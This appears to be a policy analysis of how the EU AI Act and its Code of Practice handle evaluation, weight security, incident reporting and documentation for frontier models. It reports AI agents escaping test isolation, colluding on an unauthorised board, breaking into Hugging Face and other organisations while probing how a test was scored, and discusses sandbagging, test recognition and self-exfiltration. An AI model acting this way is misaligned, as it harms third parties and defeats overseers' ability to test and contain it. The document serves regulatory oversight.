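On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions in the benchmarks tested a model's tendency to invent facts, and 31.2 per cent tested for unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI autonomously. Prandi and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks alone are insufficient evidence of a comprehensive risk assessment.

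The benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues selected make the gap in testing for loss of control look larger than it is in the laboratories. They left out programming and mathematics tests as having little direct relevance to safety, although programming ability matters for automating AI research. They also left out tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although their own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used them. The zero figures therefore apply to six general benchmarks and do not show that developers never test for loss of control. The Code does not allow signatories to rely on such benchmarks alone in a full assessment. The finding is more troubling for the exception for "similarly safe or safer" models, where low scores on lightweight benchmarks can replace outside testing. If a benchmark has no questions about evading oversight, two models with equal scores may differ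 greatly in their ability or tendency to do so.

A model's ability to recognise a test is a more fundamental difficulty. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) examined this ability using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Humans scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by experts from many countries, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

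A model that recognises a test may still answer as usual. But it could also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in real use. The Code addresses both possibilities by listing a model's ability to recognise when it is being evaluated as a source of risk, and by requiring signatories to minimise deception during tests.

Testers can check for a hidden ability by training the model further on correct solutions. If its performance improves after very little training, it probably had the ability already. Testers have no equally good remedy for a model that behaves well only when it is being watched. They can make their scenarios more realistic, read the model's written reasoning or examine its internal calculations, but none of this guarantees that the model will act the same way once it is in use.

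Current evaluations can support releasing a model that is clearly weaker than one already in safe use. For a model close to a dangerous tier, a good result is not enough to show that the risk is acceptable. The company also has to show that its safeguards would hold if the model were more capable than the tests suggested. The Code's safety margin allows for this argument, but a company can still reach the conclusion it wants by using a narrow margin.

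### AI agents

Testing is harder still when a model works as an agent, pursuing a goal over many steps and using software and other tools with little human supervision. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act was designed for a different kind of technology, because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that the law can assign responsibility to distinct companies. But an agent can acquire new tools and information as it works, and its behaviour may result from decisions by the model's developer, the firm that built the product and the customer.

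They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Months later, an improved version did much better in the company's offices. But when the same system ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The harm was trivial, but a test in one office had poorly predicted the agent's behaviour in another. An evaluator of an agent with access to a bank's payment system would face the same problem, and the potential harm would be much greater.

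The Code addresses part of this criticism. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it requires far more against misuse than the Act does. The Code's list of risk sources includes autonomy, the use of tools, weak human oversight, and collusion or conflict between AI systems. Signatories have to test a model with the tools it is likely to use. If a signatory gives its model access to new tools after release, and this materially changes what the model can do, the signatory has to complete another full assessment before offering the change to customers.

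The duty to evaluate works less well when another company adds the tools. A model's provider has to consider products that it plans or knows about, but it may never hear of a small firm that connects the model to a hospital's ordering system. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents increase this imbalance of information between companies. The firm doesn't know how the provider tested the model, and the provider doesn't know what the firm's agent can do in the hospital. This adds to Carey's concern about finished systems, because the rules may not require anyone to evaluate the model and tools together.

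## The duties to secure models and to report serious incidents

Filters, monitoring and limits on access work only while the provider controls the model. Article 55(1)(d) therefore requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. If the precautions fail and serious harm follows, Article 55(1)(c) requires the provider to report it to the AI Office. Both duties became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

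### Theft of model weights

A model's weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The provider keeps them in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. A criminal who does so can run the model on other hardware, train away its refusals and pass on copies that the provider can never recall. A stolen customer password only lets the criminal send requests, which the provider can filter and block.

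Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. Its files then take up 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. If the provider limited outgoing traffic from those servers to ten million bits per second, the theft would take more than 18 days, and the security staff would have a much better chance of noticing it.

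Recital 115 mentions accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and attempts to get round safety measures. It suggests protecting servers, algorithms and data sets as well as weights. The physical infrastructure matters because a technician could remove a disk from a data centre without having to defeat any of the network's defences.

### The security goal in the Code

The Act does not define "adequate" protection. The European Commission's text of the Code of Practice requires each signatory to set a security goal that specifies which attackers its defences must withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect. It must also take account of the current and probable future abilities of the company's models.

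The five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, help to show how demanding this is. The lowest level stops amateurs, the third withstands organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth withstands the most capable states when stealing the weights is among their top priorities. The attackers that the Code names expressly correspond roughly to the third level. The Code covers states only if a company should expect them to attack. The developer of one of the world's best models should clearly expect this, but the company sets its own security goal, and the AI Office would have to challenge a goal that leaves states out.

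The Code lists protective measures, including encryption, a register of every device that holds the weights, and regular security reviews by outsiders. A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same purpose, and may phase measures in as a model becomes more capable.

The Code calls for background checks on people who could obtain the weights and strict limits on how many have access, because an insider, such as an engineer with gambling debts, might copy a model and sell it. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. A model with access to its developer's computers might sabotage the developer's work or copy its own weights to an outside server, which specialists call self-exfiltration. Signatories are therefore expected to run models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to prevent a program from reaching other systems.

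Article 55(1)(d) is about protecting the model, although a sandbox also protects outsiders from it. If an agent leaves its sandbox and attacks another company without taking any weights, the duty to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control is more relevant.

The Code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing such a model. The exemption covers more models as downloadable ones improve, so a company may be able to relax the protection of a model that was once among the best. The old model's capabilities are still dangerous, but securing it no longer prevents that danger because anyone can download a more capable model.

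### What counts as a serious incident

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025)), only China and the European Union had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The European duty depends on the definition in Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, quotes in its commentary. A serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

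- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under Union law that are intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

If a model that helps to dispatch ambulances misspells street names and the staff correct them, that is an ordinary malfunction. If a researcher discovers that a caller could use a certain phrase to send every ambulance to the wrong district, the model has a vulnerability, even if nobody has used the phrase. If the model sends an ambulance to the wrong town and a dispatcher notices in time, that is a near miss. If nobody notices and the patient dies because help comes late, that is a serious incident. The model need not be the only cause, since the definition includes harm to which it leads indirectly.

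Only the death triggers the duty to report under Article 55(1)(c), although the provider can learn more about how to prevent it from the other three events. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a post on a training firm's blog, that the Act does not mention near misses. Under the Code, near misses can oblige a signatory to reassess its rules for managing risk or to update what it has told the AI Office about a model. A final report on a serious incident must also include patterns in near misses that are probably connected with it, so Hennis is not quite right that the Code uses near misses for tracking dangers and not for reporting.

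The definition of a serious incident was written for AI systems, while Article 55 applies to the providers of models. A provider that argued a fault in its model was not an incident "of an AI system" would rarely succeed, because a model can hardly hurt anyone until someone gives it an interface, instructions or tools, which make it part of a system. This is also true of an agent in a laboratory. The theft of weights is a harder case, because the stolen files are not a functioning system and the theft may not cause any of the listed harms until months later. The Code fills this gap for signatories by requiring them to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of weights.

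### Deadlines and the content of reports

The Act requires a report "without undue delay" and sets no number of days. The Code's deadlines for the first report depend on the type of harm, as summarised in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*:

| Harm to which the model led, or probably led | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
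| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A company has twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack. The shorter deadline for cyberattacks makes sense because an attack may still be under way, and an early warning can help others protect themselves.

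The first report must give the incident's dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. It must also describe the company's response and any action the company recommends to the authorities. The company must state what it does not yet know. Until the incident is resolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

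Signatories can cover several similar incidents in one report if they meet the deadlines for the earliest. They must keep their records for at least five years. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and databases, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

The Commission has published a template for these reports, but act legal criticises it for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The Commission also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to data breach notifications under the Union's privacy law, which do not automatically lead to a penalty. The assurance gives companies one less reason not to report, but they may still fear bad publicity or a lawsuit.

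### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how AI agents escaped from isolation during the company's tests of their hacking abilities and broke into the platform between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

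OpenAI allowed METR to investigate, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should each have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, although some press accounts, including Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), said they were hunting for the answers.

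OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that the Office found the disclosure insufficient and that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all.

### Models that are not yet on the market

In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission repeats its view that the duties begin with the main training run. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, argue in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that the current rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier described the law's reach more narrowly than the Commission had to Soares. He said the law is enforceable from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control "that affects the EU's internal market".

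The Act's wording gives the members of Parliament a good argument. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on models before they reach the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and OpenAI's agents did reach the internet. But Article 3(57) defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated, so the incident may not meet that definition.

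The Commission has a better argument if the model under test is a version of one already on sale. Under its guidelines, a later version from the same training run counts as the same model, so the duty would cover an unreleased improved version. For an entirely new model, the Commission must rely mainly on the mention of development in recital 115. Since a recital cannot override Article 2(8), a court might well side with the members of Parliament there.

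Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation. Such laws usually apply from when a product goes on sale, because until then it can hardly hurt a customer. But an agent can hurt other people while it is being tested, which is a strong reason to read the duty broadly, though it would be safer for the legislators to say so in the text.

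OpenAI has signed the Code and so committed itself to reporting incidents throughout a model's life, which makes the legal question less important for OpenAI than for a company that has not signed. The timing of the attack creates a separate problem. OpenAI already had to comply in July, but the Commission could not punish it before enforcement began on 2 August. A failure that continued after that date, such as an incident that was still unreported, would be easier to pursue.

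### The seriousness of the harm

The attack killed nobody and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. It could have involved an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations if the agents had obtained personal data that someone had failed to protect as privacy law requires. Fischer and Presta write that most reported attacks by escaped agents exposed no personal data.

The remaining possibility is serious harm to property. The Commission has drafted guidance on this term for high-risk AI systems, which are covered by a separate reporting duty in Article 73. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), seriousness under the draft depends on how important the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. Hugging Face could repair its servers and replace its passwords, which suggests that the harm was temporary. Doing so may still have been expensive, and the Act does not specify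 whether a company's data count as its property.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the attack is reportable. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. They add that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

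For OpenAI, the Code settles most of this, since it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable events. The Act alone would probably not require a report unless the damage to Hugging Face was considerable. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* mentions similar cases at Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot. Meta, which has not signed the Code, could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage falls outside Article 3(49), and the Commission could answer only with its own non-binding guidelines.

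The number of agents makes little difference here because they all belonged to one company, but it would matter if agents from several providers had acted together. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance on high-risk systems for assuming that one system causes one incident. It gives the example of German fuel prices, which rose when different sellers' pricing programs reacted to one another. In such a case, each provider could say that its own model had done nothing serious.

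### The start of the deadline

Under the Code, the reporting period begins when a signatory learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved in the incident. If OpenAI first had good reason to suspect this on 20 July, its first report was due by 25 July. If it reported that day, its first update was due by 22 August.

The deadline most naturally runs from 20 July, unless someone at OpenAI had already connected the break-in at Hugging Face with OpenAI's hacking test. One could argue for an earlier date, because Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July described a break-in that had taken place while OpenAI was running the test, and OpenAI's own records contained the agents' messages. But OpenAI could have had this evidence in its logs without knowing what it meant.

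According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of the incidents before going public. It is therefore plausible that OpenAI gave its first warning in time, but a conversation with officials is not yet an initial report with everything the Code requires.

If the reporting deadline starts only when a company learns of an incident, a company that pays less attention gets more time. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as a noticeboard. Four independent researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The deadline could not start until OpenAI noticed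 this activity.

The Code requires companies to monitor their models, which partly prevents them from benefiting from ignorance. Hennis observes that one method it suggests is to watch public forums for unusual patterns of use, which might have revealed the activity on DseWiki. If a company discovers an incident very late, the AI Office can therefore ask whether the company was monitoring properly, even if it reported the incident within five days of discovering it.

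### Incidents outside Europe

Article 55(1)(c) does not require the harm to occur in the Union. Of the four kinds of harm in Article 3(49), only the one about fundamental rights mentions Union law, and the other three have no geographical limit. On this wording, a provider that sells its model in Europe would have to report a death that the model caused in Australia. This makes sense if reporting is meant to prevent the next incident, because the same model could cause the same harm in Europe. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system as one of the purposes of reporting for high-risk systems.

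Regnier's remark about effects on the internal market suggests a narrower view. That view would fit the definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the Union market. But he was talking about when the Commission can enforce the law, and a company may have to inform an authority even if the authority then decides not to act.

Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, but its founders are French, it has an office in Paris and many European developers use the platform. OpenAI could hardly have argued that the attack had nothing to do with Europe. A link to Europe would be harder to show for the breach of an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before informing the Australian government, and then wrote to a general address for public enquiries. The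 company later apologised. Unless the breach permanently damaged the statistics, doubt about whether the harm was serious enough would be a greater obstacle to a European reporting duty than the location.

### Anthropic's test incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Help Net Security explains that a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet when they should have been isolated. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and dates the earliest test to April. One of the models published a malicious program that ran on 15 systems.

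The barrier around these models was already open, so they did not have to escape. Anthropic might say that the models did the task they were given in the test and that the mistake was human. This would not exempt it from reporting, because Article 3(49) covers any "incident" and does not require a malfunction or bad intent. The cause matters later because it affects the choice of remedy. Anthropic had to check its network settings, while OpenAI also had to find out why hundreds of agents had cooperated without permission.

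In the Anthropic case, the internal model raises the same doubt as OpenAI's agents about whether the Act covers unreleased models. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, that doubt does not apply to any break-in that took place after the model, or another version of it, had gone on sale in the Union. One series of tests could therefore include both incidents that the Act covers and incidents that it arguably does not.

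At least three months passed between the first break-in and the public disclosure. If Anthropic discovered the break-ins only in July, it could still have met a five-day deadline. But the organisations it had broken into would have spent those months not knowing where the attack had come from, or possibly that it had happened.

### The questions of 6 November 2026

The AI Office sent general requests for information in August and further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists about the further questions in Lisbon a few days later. She said the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but did not have the full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*).

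The AI Office wants to know how many incidents occurred, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their practices, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* (Diário de Notícias). It has also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

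Virkkunen said that companies must "always" report incidents. The duty is narrower, since it covers only serious ones. That the Commission learned of a case from a newspaper therefore does not prove that a company broke the law. It does show that the Commission depends on others for much of what it knows, as the incidents for which the discovery is on record confirm:

| Incident | Who made it known | Report to the AI Office |
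|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | The victim, four days before OpenAI identified its agents | Yes |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic informed the Commission before the public |
| DseWiki, May to July | Independent researchers | Accounts conflict |
| RubyGems, May | Independent researchers | No formal report by mid-September |

RubyGems is a library from which programmers download software. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports the researchers' claim that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI answered that it could not confirm the claim and that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks. According to The Brussels Times, the library's operator suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. A four-day suspension is neither irreversible nor obviously serious harm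 to property, so OpenAI could defend its decision not to report the incident under the Act. Under the Code, it would have to explain why the incident was not a serious cybersecurity breach.

Hennis and Infobae write that OpenAI had filed a report on DseWiki, but Euractiv says that it had not. Regnier confirmed in September that the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI, but he did not name the incident in the words Infobae quotes, and he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. If journalists who follow the subject cannot tell which incidents a company has reported, the public cannot check whether the reporting duty works.

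Virkkunen said the Commission's knowledge also has gaps because companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Honest companies cannot report what they have not noticed, and larger fines would help only if they led to better monitoring. The other weakness is that a company decides whether an event is serious enough to report. Euractiv infers from the cases of RubyGems and DseWiki that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty narrowly. In September, OpenAI announced a new internal framework meant to speed up its reporting.

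Other people can supply some of the missing information. Help Net Security explains that the AI Office's channel for people who work with providers is anonymous and lets the Office ask follow-up questions. These people may know about an incident that their managers have decided not to report, but they cannot reveal one that the whole company has overlooked. The independent researchers and Hugging Face could reveal such an incident because they saw the effects from outside.

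In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three organisations urged European leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves. For incidents, that would mean comparing a company's reports with its own records. The Code requires signatories to document relevant information before anything serious happens and to keep it for years. Instead of relying on a company's judgement about what to report, the AI Office could ask for the company's records of near misses over the past six months and check whether the company had classified any serious incident as a minor one.

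Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office has opened an investigation, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also says the Union is investigating both companies. Virkkunen was more cautious in Lisbon, saying that enforcement always begins with requests for information and that opening an investigation was also possible. Uuk's newsletter of 24 November still described the Commission as gathering information about incidents from the companies.

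## Technical documentation and what it lets a regulator check

The AI Office can check a provider's account of an incident against the provider's own records only if those records were well kept beforehand. The Act and the Code of Practice therefore require providers to document how they built a model, what it can do and why they decided to release it. Providers send some of these documents to the AI Office automatically, keep others until the Office requests them, and prepare others for customers or the public.

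### Six kinds of document

The European Commission's *Article 53* refers to two annexes for the details of a provider's documentation. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the file for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum information for downstream providers. The summary of training content is for the public. Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter also write a Safety and Security Framework, which contains the company's general rules for managing systemic risk, and a Model Report, which shows how the company applied those rules to a particular model.

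Many developers also publish a system card with each new model, describing the model's tests, weaknesses and safeguards. The Act does not require system cards. Under the Code, signatories must publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so each developer largely decides what its system card contains.

| Document | Main content | Readers | Timing |
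|---|---|---|---|
| Annex XI file | Design, training, data, computation and energy; for models with systemic risk, also evaluations and safeguards | AI Office on request; national authorities through the Office | Ready at release, then kept up to date |
| Annex XII information | What the model is for and how to build it into a product | Downstream providers | At release; answers to further questions within 14 days |
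| Summary of training content | Kinds and sources of training material | Everyone | Once the model is on the market |
| Safety and Security Framework | Risk tiers, safeguards, forecasts and responsibilities | AI Office | At least two weeks before release; assessment at least once a year |
| Model Report | Test results, and reasons for accepting one model's risks | AI Office | By release; updates every six months for the most capable models |
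| System card | Whatever the developer chooses to publish | Everyone | Usually at release |

The summary of training content must follow a template from the AI Office. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* calls this template mandatory, unlike the voluntary Code. The template's categories include web crawling, public datasets, private datasets obtained from others, user data and synthetic data. If the summary shows that a company crawled the web, a newspaper that refused to have its articles used for training can ask whether the company respected that refusal. The category alone would not prove that the company used a particular article, and would reveal little about whether the model had learned virology.

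### Section 1 of Annex XI

The Code combines Section 1 of Annex XI and Annex XII in one form, which signatories can fill in or replace with their own document. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* uses crosses to show whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, so a completed form gives an overview of a model but leaves out most of the engineering detail.

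The provider first identifies the model by giving the model's name, its versions and any model it is based on, so the Office can tell whether it needs to apply the one-third rule for modifications. The provider also gives the dates of the model's first release anywhere and its release in the Union, which the Office can use to check whether an older model has until August 2027 to comply.

If customers can download the model, the provider can supply a secure hash, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The Office can then confirm that the files it tests are the ones the provider documented. For a model that runs on the provider's own servers, a web address is enough, but it proves less because the provider can replace the model without changing the address.

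The next items cover the licence, distribution methods, and the uses the provider intends or forbids. The Office can compare these with the provider's advertising. If the provider forbids medical use in the form but sells the model to hospitals as a diagnostic aid, it will have to explain the contradiction.

The provider should describe the architecture in about 20 words, from which a specialist can learn little more than which family the model belongs to. Another 400 words cover the training stages and what the provider optimised the model to do, and 200 explain the main design choices. From these answers, the Office can learn whether the provider trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, but not how well that training worked.

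The provider must state the type, origin and amount of the data and describe how it selected and cleaned them. It must also describe any methods it used to detect bias or unsuitable sources, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. If the image generator behind Grok was a general-purpose model, a supervisor could have used this entry in January 2026 to check whether the developer had looked for such images in the training data. The entry describes the search but does not include the data, so the supervisor could not have told how many images the search had missed.

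Computation is easier to check because several entries have to agree. The model from the earlier example, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider must also state the training time in hardware days, which is the number of chips multiplied by the days they ran. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, training should take about

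3.8 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400) ≈ 1.1 million hardware days,

since a day has 86,400 seconds. If each chip and its share of the cooling draw one kilowatt, the energy used is about 26,000 megawatt-hours, which the provider must report as well. A provider that reported these hardware days but only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold for systemic risk, would have to explain why its chips did less than a quarter of the expected work.

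This check reveals only large discrepancies, because providers may round hardware days to one significant figure and chips differ in efficiency. A provider that falsified all the figures consistently would also pass. Honest mistakes, such as the probable mix-up between two versions of ESM3, are easier to find.

A provider may leave out the energy figure if a supplier of computing services withholds the data, but should disclose what is missing. The provider also reports the computation needed for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. This helps the Office estimate the environmental impact of running the model, or how many copies of it a thief could run on a given number of chips.

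National authorities receive less precise figures, with computation given only to the nearest power of ten, so they may be unable to tell a model just above 10^25 FLOP from one that used several times as much. This precision is usually enough for supervising products.

### Section 2 of Annex XI

Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk. It covers evaluation strategies and results, adversarial testing and system architecture. Signatories of the Code fulfil it by keeping detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety mitigations.

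The Office can use the description of the evaluations to repeat a test or judge whether a low score resulted from poor methods. A good account of the adversarial testing would also include how long specialists attacked the safeguards and which attacks succeeded. This helps the Office judge how robust the safeguards are.

The system architecture shows where the safeguards are. A company might test its model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests, but install the filter only in its own chatbot. Firms that buy direct access to the model would not have the filter, so the test results would not apply to their products. The Office could discover this from a diagram of how the components are connected. But the provider has to describe only the integrations it knows about, so the products of small customers may be missing.

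### Information for downstream providers

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information a firm needs to build a product with a model, including the model's intended tasks, required software, maximum input size, licence, and the type and origin of its training data. The list also includes the number of parameters, although the form gives downstream providers only a range, such as 100 to 500 billion.

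Annex XII does not mention test results. A firm that builds an ordering system for hospitals would learn that the model accepts text and images, but not how often it confuses two drugs. Article 53 requires the information to give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so the firm can ask for more. The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to provide any additional information the firm needs within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, though they may still protect their trade secrets. But it is difficult for the firm to ask about a weakness it has not heard of.

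### Open-source models with systemic risk

Article 53(2) exempts free and open-source models from both the Annex XI file and the Annex XII information. This makes sense for most of these models, because customers and authorities can already get much of what the documents would contain from the published parameters and information on architecture and use.

Models with systemic risk lose the exemption for two good reasons. The first is that the published files lack the information that matters most for systemic risk. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters but cannot see how many tokens the developer trained it on, so they cannot calculate whether its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The files also do not show which dangerous abilities the developer tested for or which results it ignored.

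The other reason is that nobody can recall an open model or add a filter to copies of it, so the Office needs a record of the tests done before release.

Researchers everywhere can examine an open model, and the AI Office can download and test it without the company's help. Developers of open models can therefore object, with some force, that they face more scrutiny than a closed company does by supplying documents. But outside tests begin after the release, when the risk may already be irreversible.

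### When documents are due and how long companies keep them

Under the European Commission's text of the Code, a company must complete internal approval of its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Model Report is due by the day of release. A company acting in good faith can submit it up to 15 business days late if it immediately provides an interim report that explains why it accepts the risks and describes any developments that materially change the risk landscape.

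For example, if a company notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 and releases its model on 1 September, its deadlines are:

- 31 May 2027 for confirming the Framework;
- 1 September 2027 for the Model Report, or 22 September with an interim report;
- 1 March 2028 for the first regular update of the Model Report, if the model is among the company's most capable;
- 1 September 2028 for the first annual assessment of the Framework.

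The regular update is unnecessary if the model has not changed, if the company will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. But the company must update the report sooner if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. After other events, such as a near miss, it only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time".

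Each new version of a Framework or Model Report needs a changelog, a dated list of what the company changed and why. In the annual assessment, the company must record any time it did not follow its own Framework. A supervisor could use these records to find out, for example, whether a company skipped a promised test.

The Framework also allocates responsibilities. A company can meet the Code's standard by assigning the monitoring of systemic risk to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The Model Report describes how the company decided to proceed. A regulator can use the two documents together to check whether the person who judged the risk was also responsible for commercial results.

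Signatories must keep the technical documentation, including old versions, for ten years after the model's release, which in the example means until September 2037. This helps if a fault is discovered years later or a company denies having known about it. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions on risk, but the Code sets no separate retention period for those records. A company can leave them in various emails and meeting notes and compile them only when the Office asks.

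### A claim traced through the documents

Suppose a company claims its model gives attackers no meaningful help breaking into computers. It gave the model 200 tasks that professional hackers can do, such as finding a flaw in a web server. The model completed 12, failed 128 and refused 60, so the company reports a success rate of 6 per cent.

"Meaningful" has no fixed definition, so the Office starts with the Framework. The company sets its first dangerous tier there at 20 per cent, which seems to leave a comfortable margin. The changelog would show whether the company raised the figure from 5 per cent a month before the release.

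The Model Report must explain how the company scored its tests. In this case, it counted refusals as failures. But a refusal does not show that a model lacks the ability, and an attacker may get round it. Excluding refusals, the success rate is 12 out of 140, or 8.6 per cent. If every refusal counts as a success, it is 72 out of 200, or 36 per cent, well above the dangerous tier.

OpenAI used the strictest of these methods for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes and so accepted the risk of overestimating the model. The company in the example made the opposite choice. If its report gives the number of refusals, the Office can recalculate the result and ask the company to test a version of the model that does not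 refuse.

Even if the company forgot to mention the refusals, the Office might notice them, because a Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 60 of 200 attempts were refusals, five samples would have an 84 per cent chance of including at least one.

The samples are less useful for finding rare events. If the model wrote in two of the 200 attempts that it suspected a test, and then stopped trying, five random samples would include at least one of those attempts only 5 per cent of the time. Requesting 100 samples would raise the chance to 75 per cent, but the Office would already have to be suspicious to ask for them.

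The Office could find grounds for suspicion by comparing the documents. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* proposes such comparisons for the model specification, the part of the report that describes how a model is meant to behave. The Office would look in the Framework, the test results and the company's advertising for intended behaviours missing from the specification. If the company in the example advertised its model to security firms as an expert at finding flaws, that would also cast doubt on the 6 per cent, as would a much higher result in an external evaluator's report.

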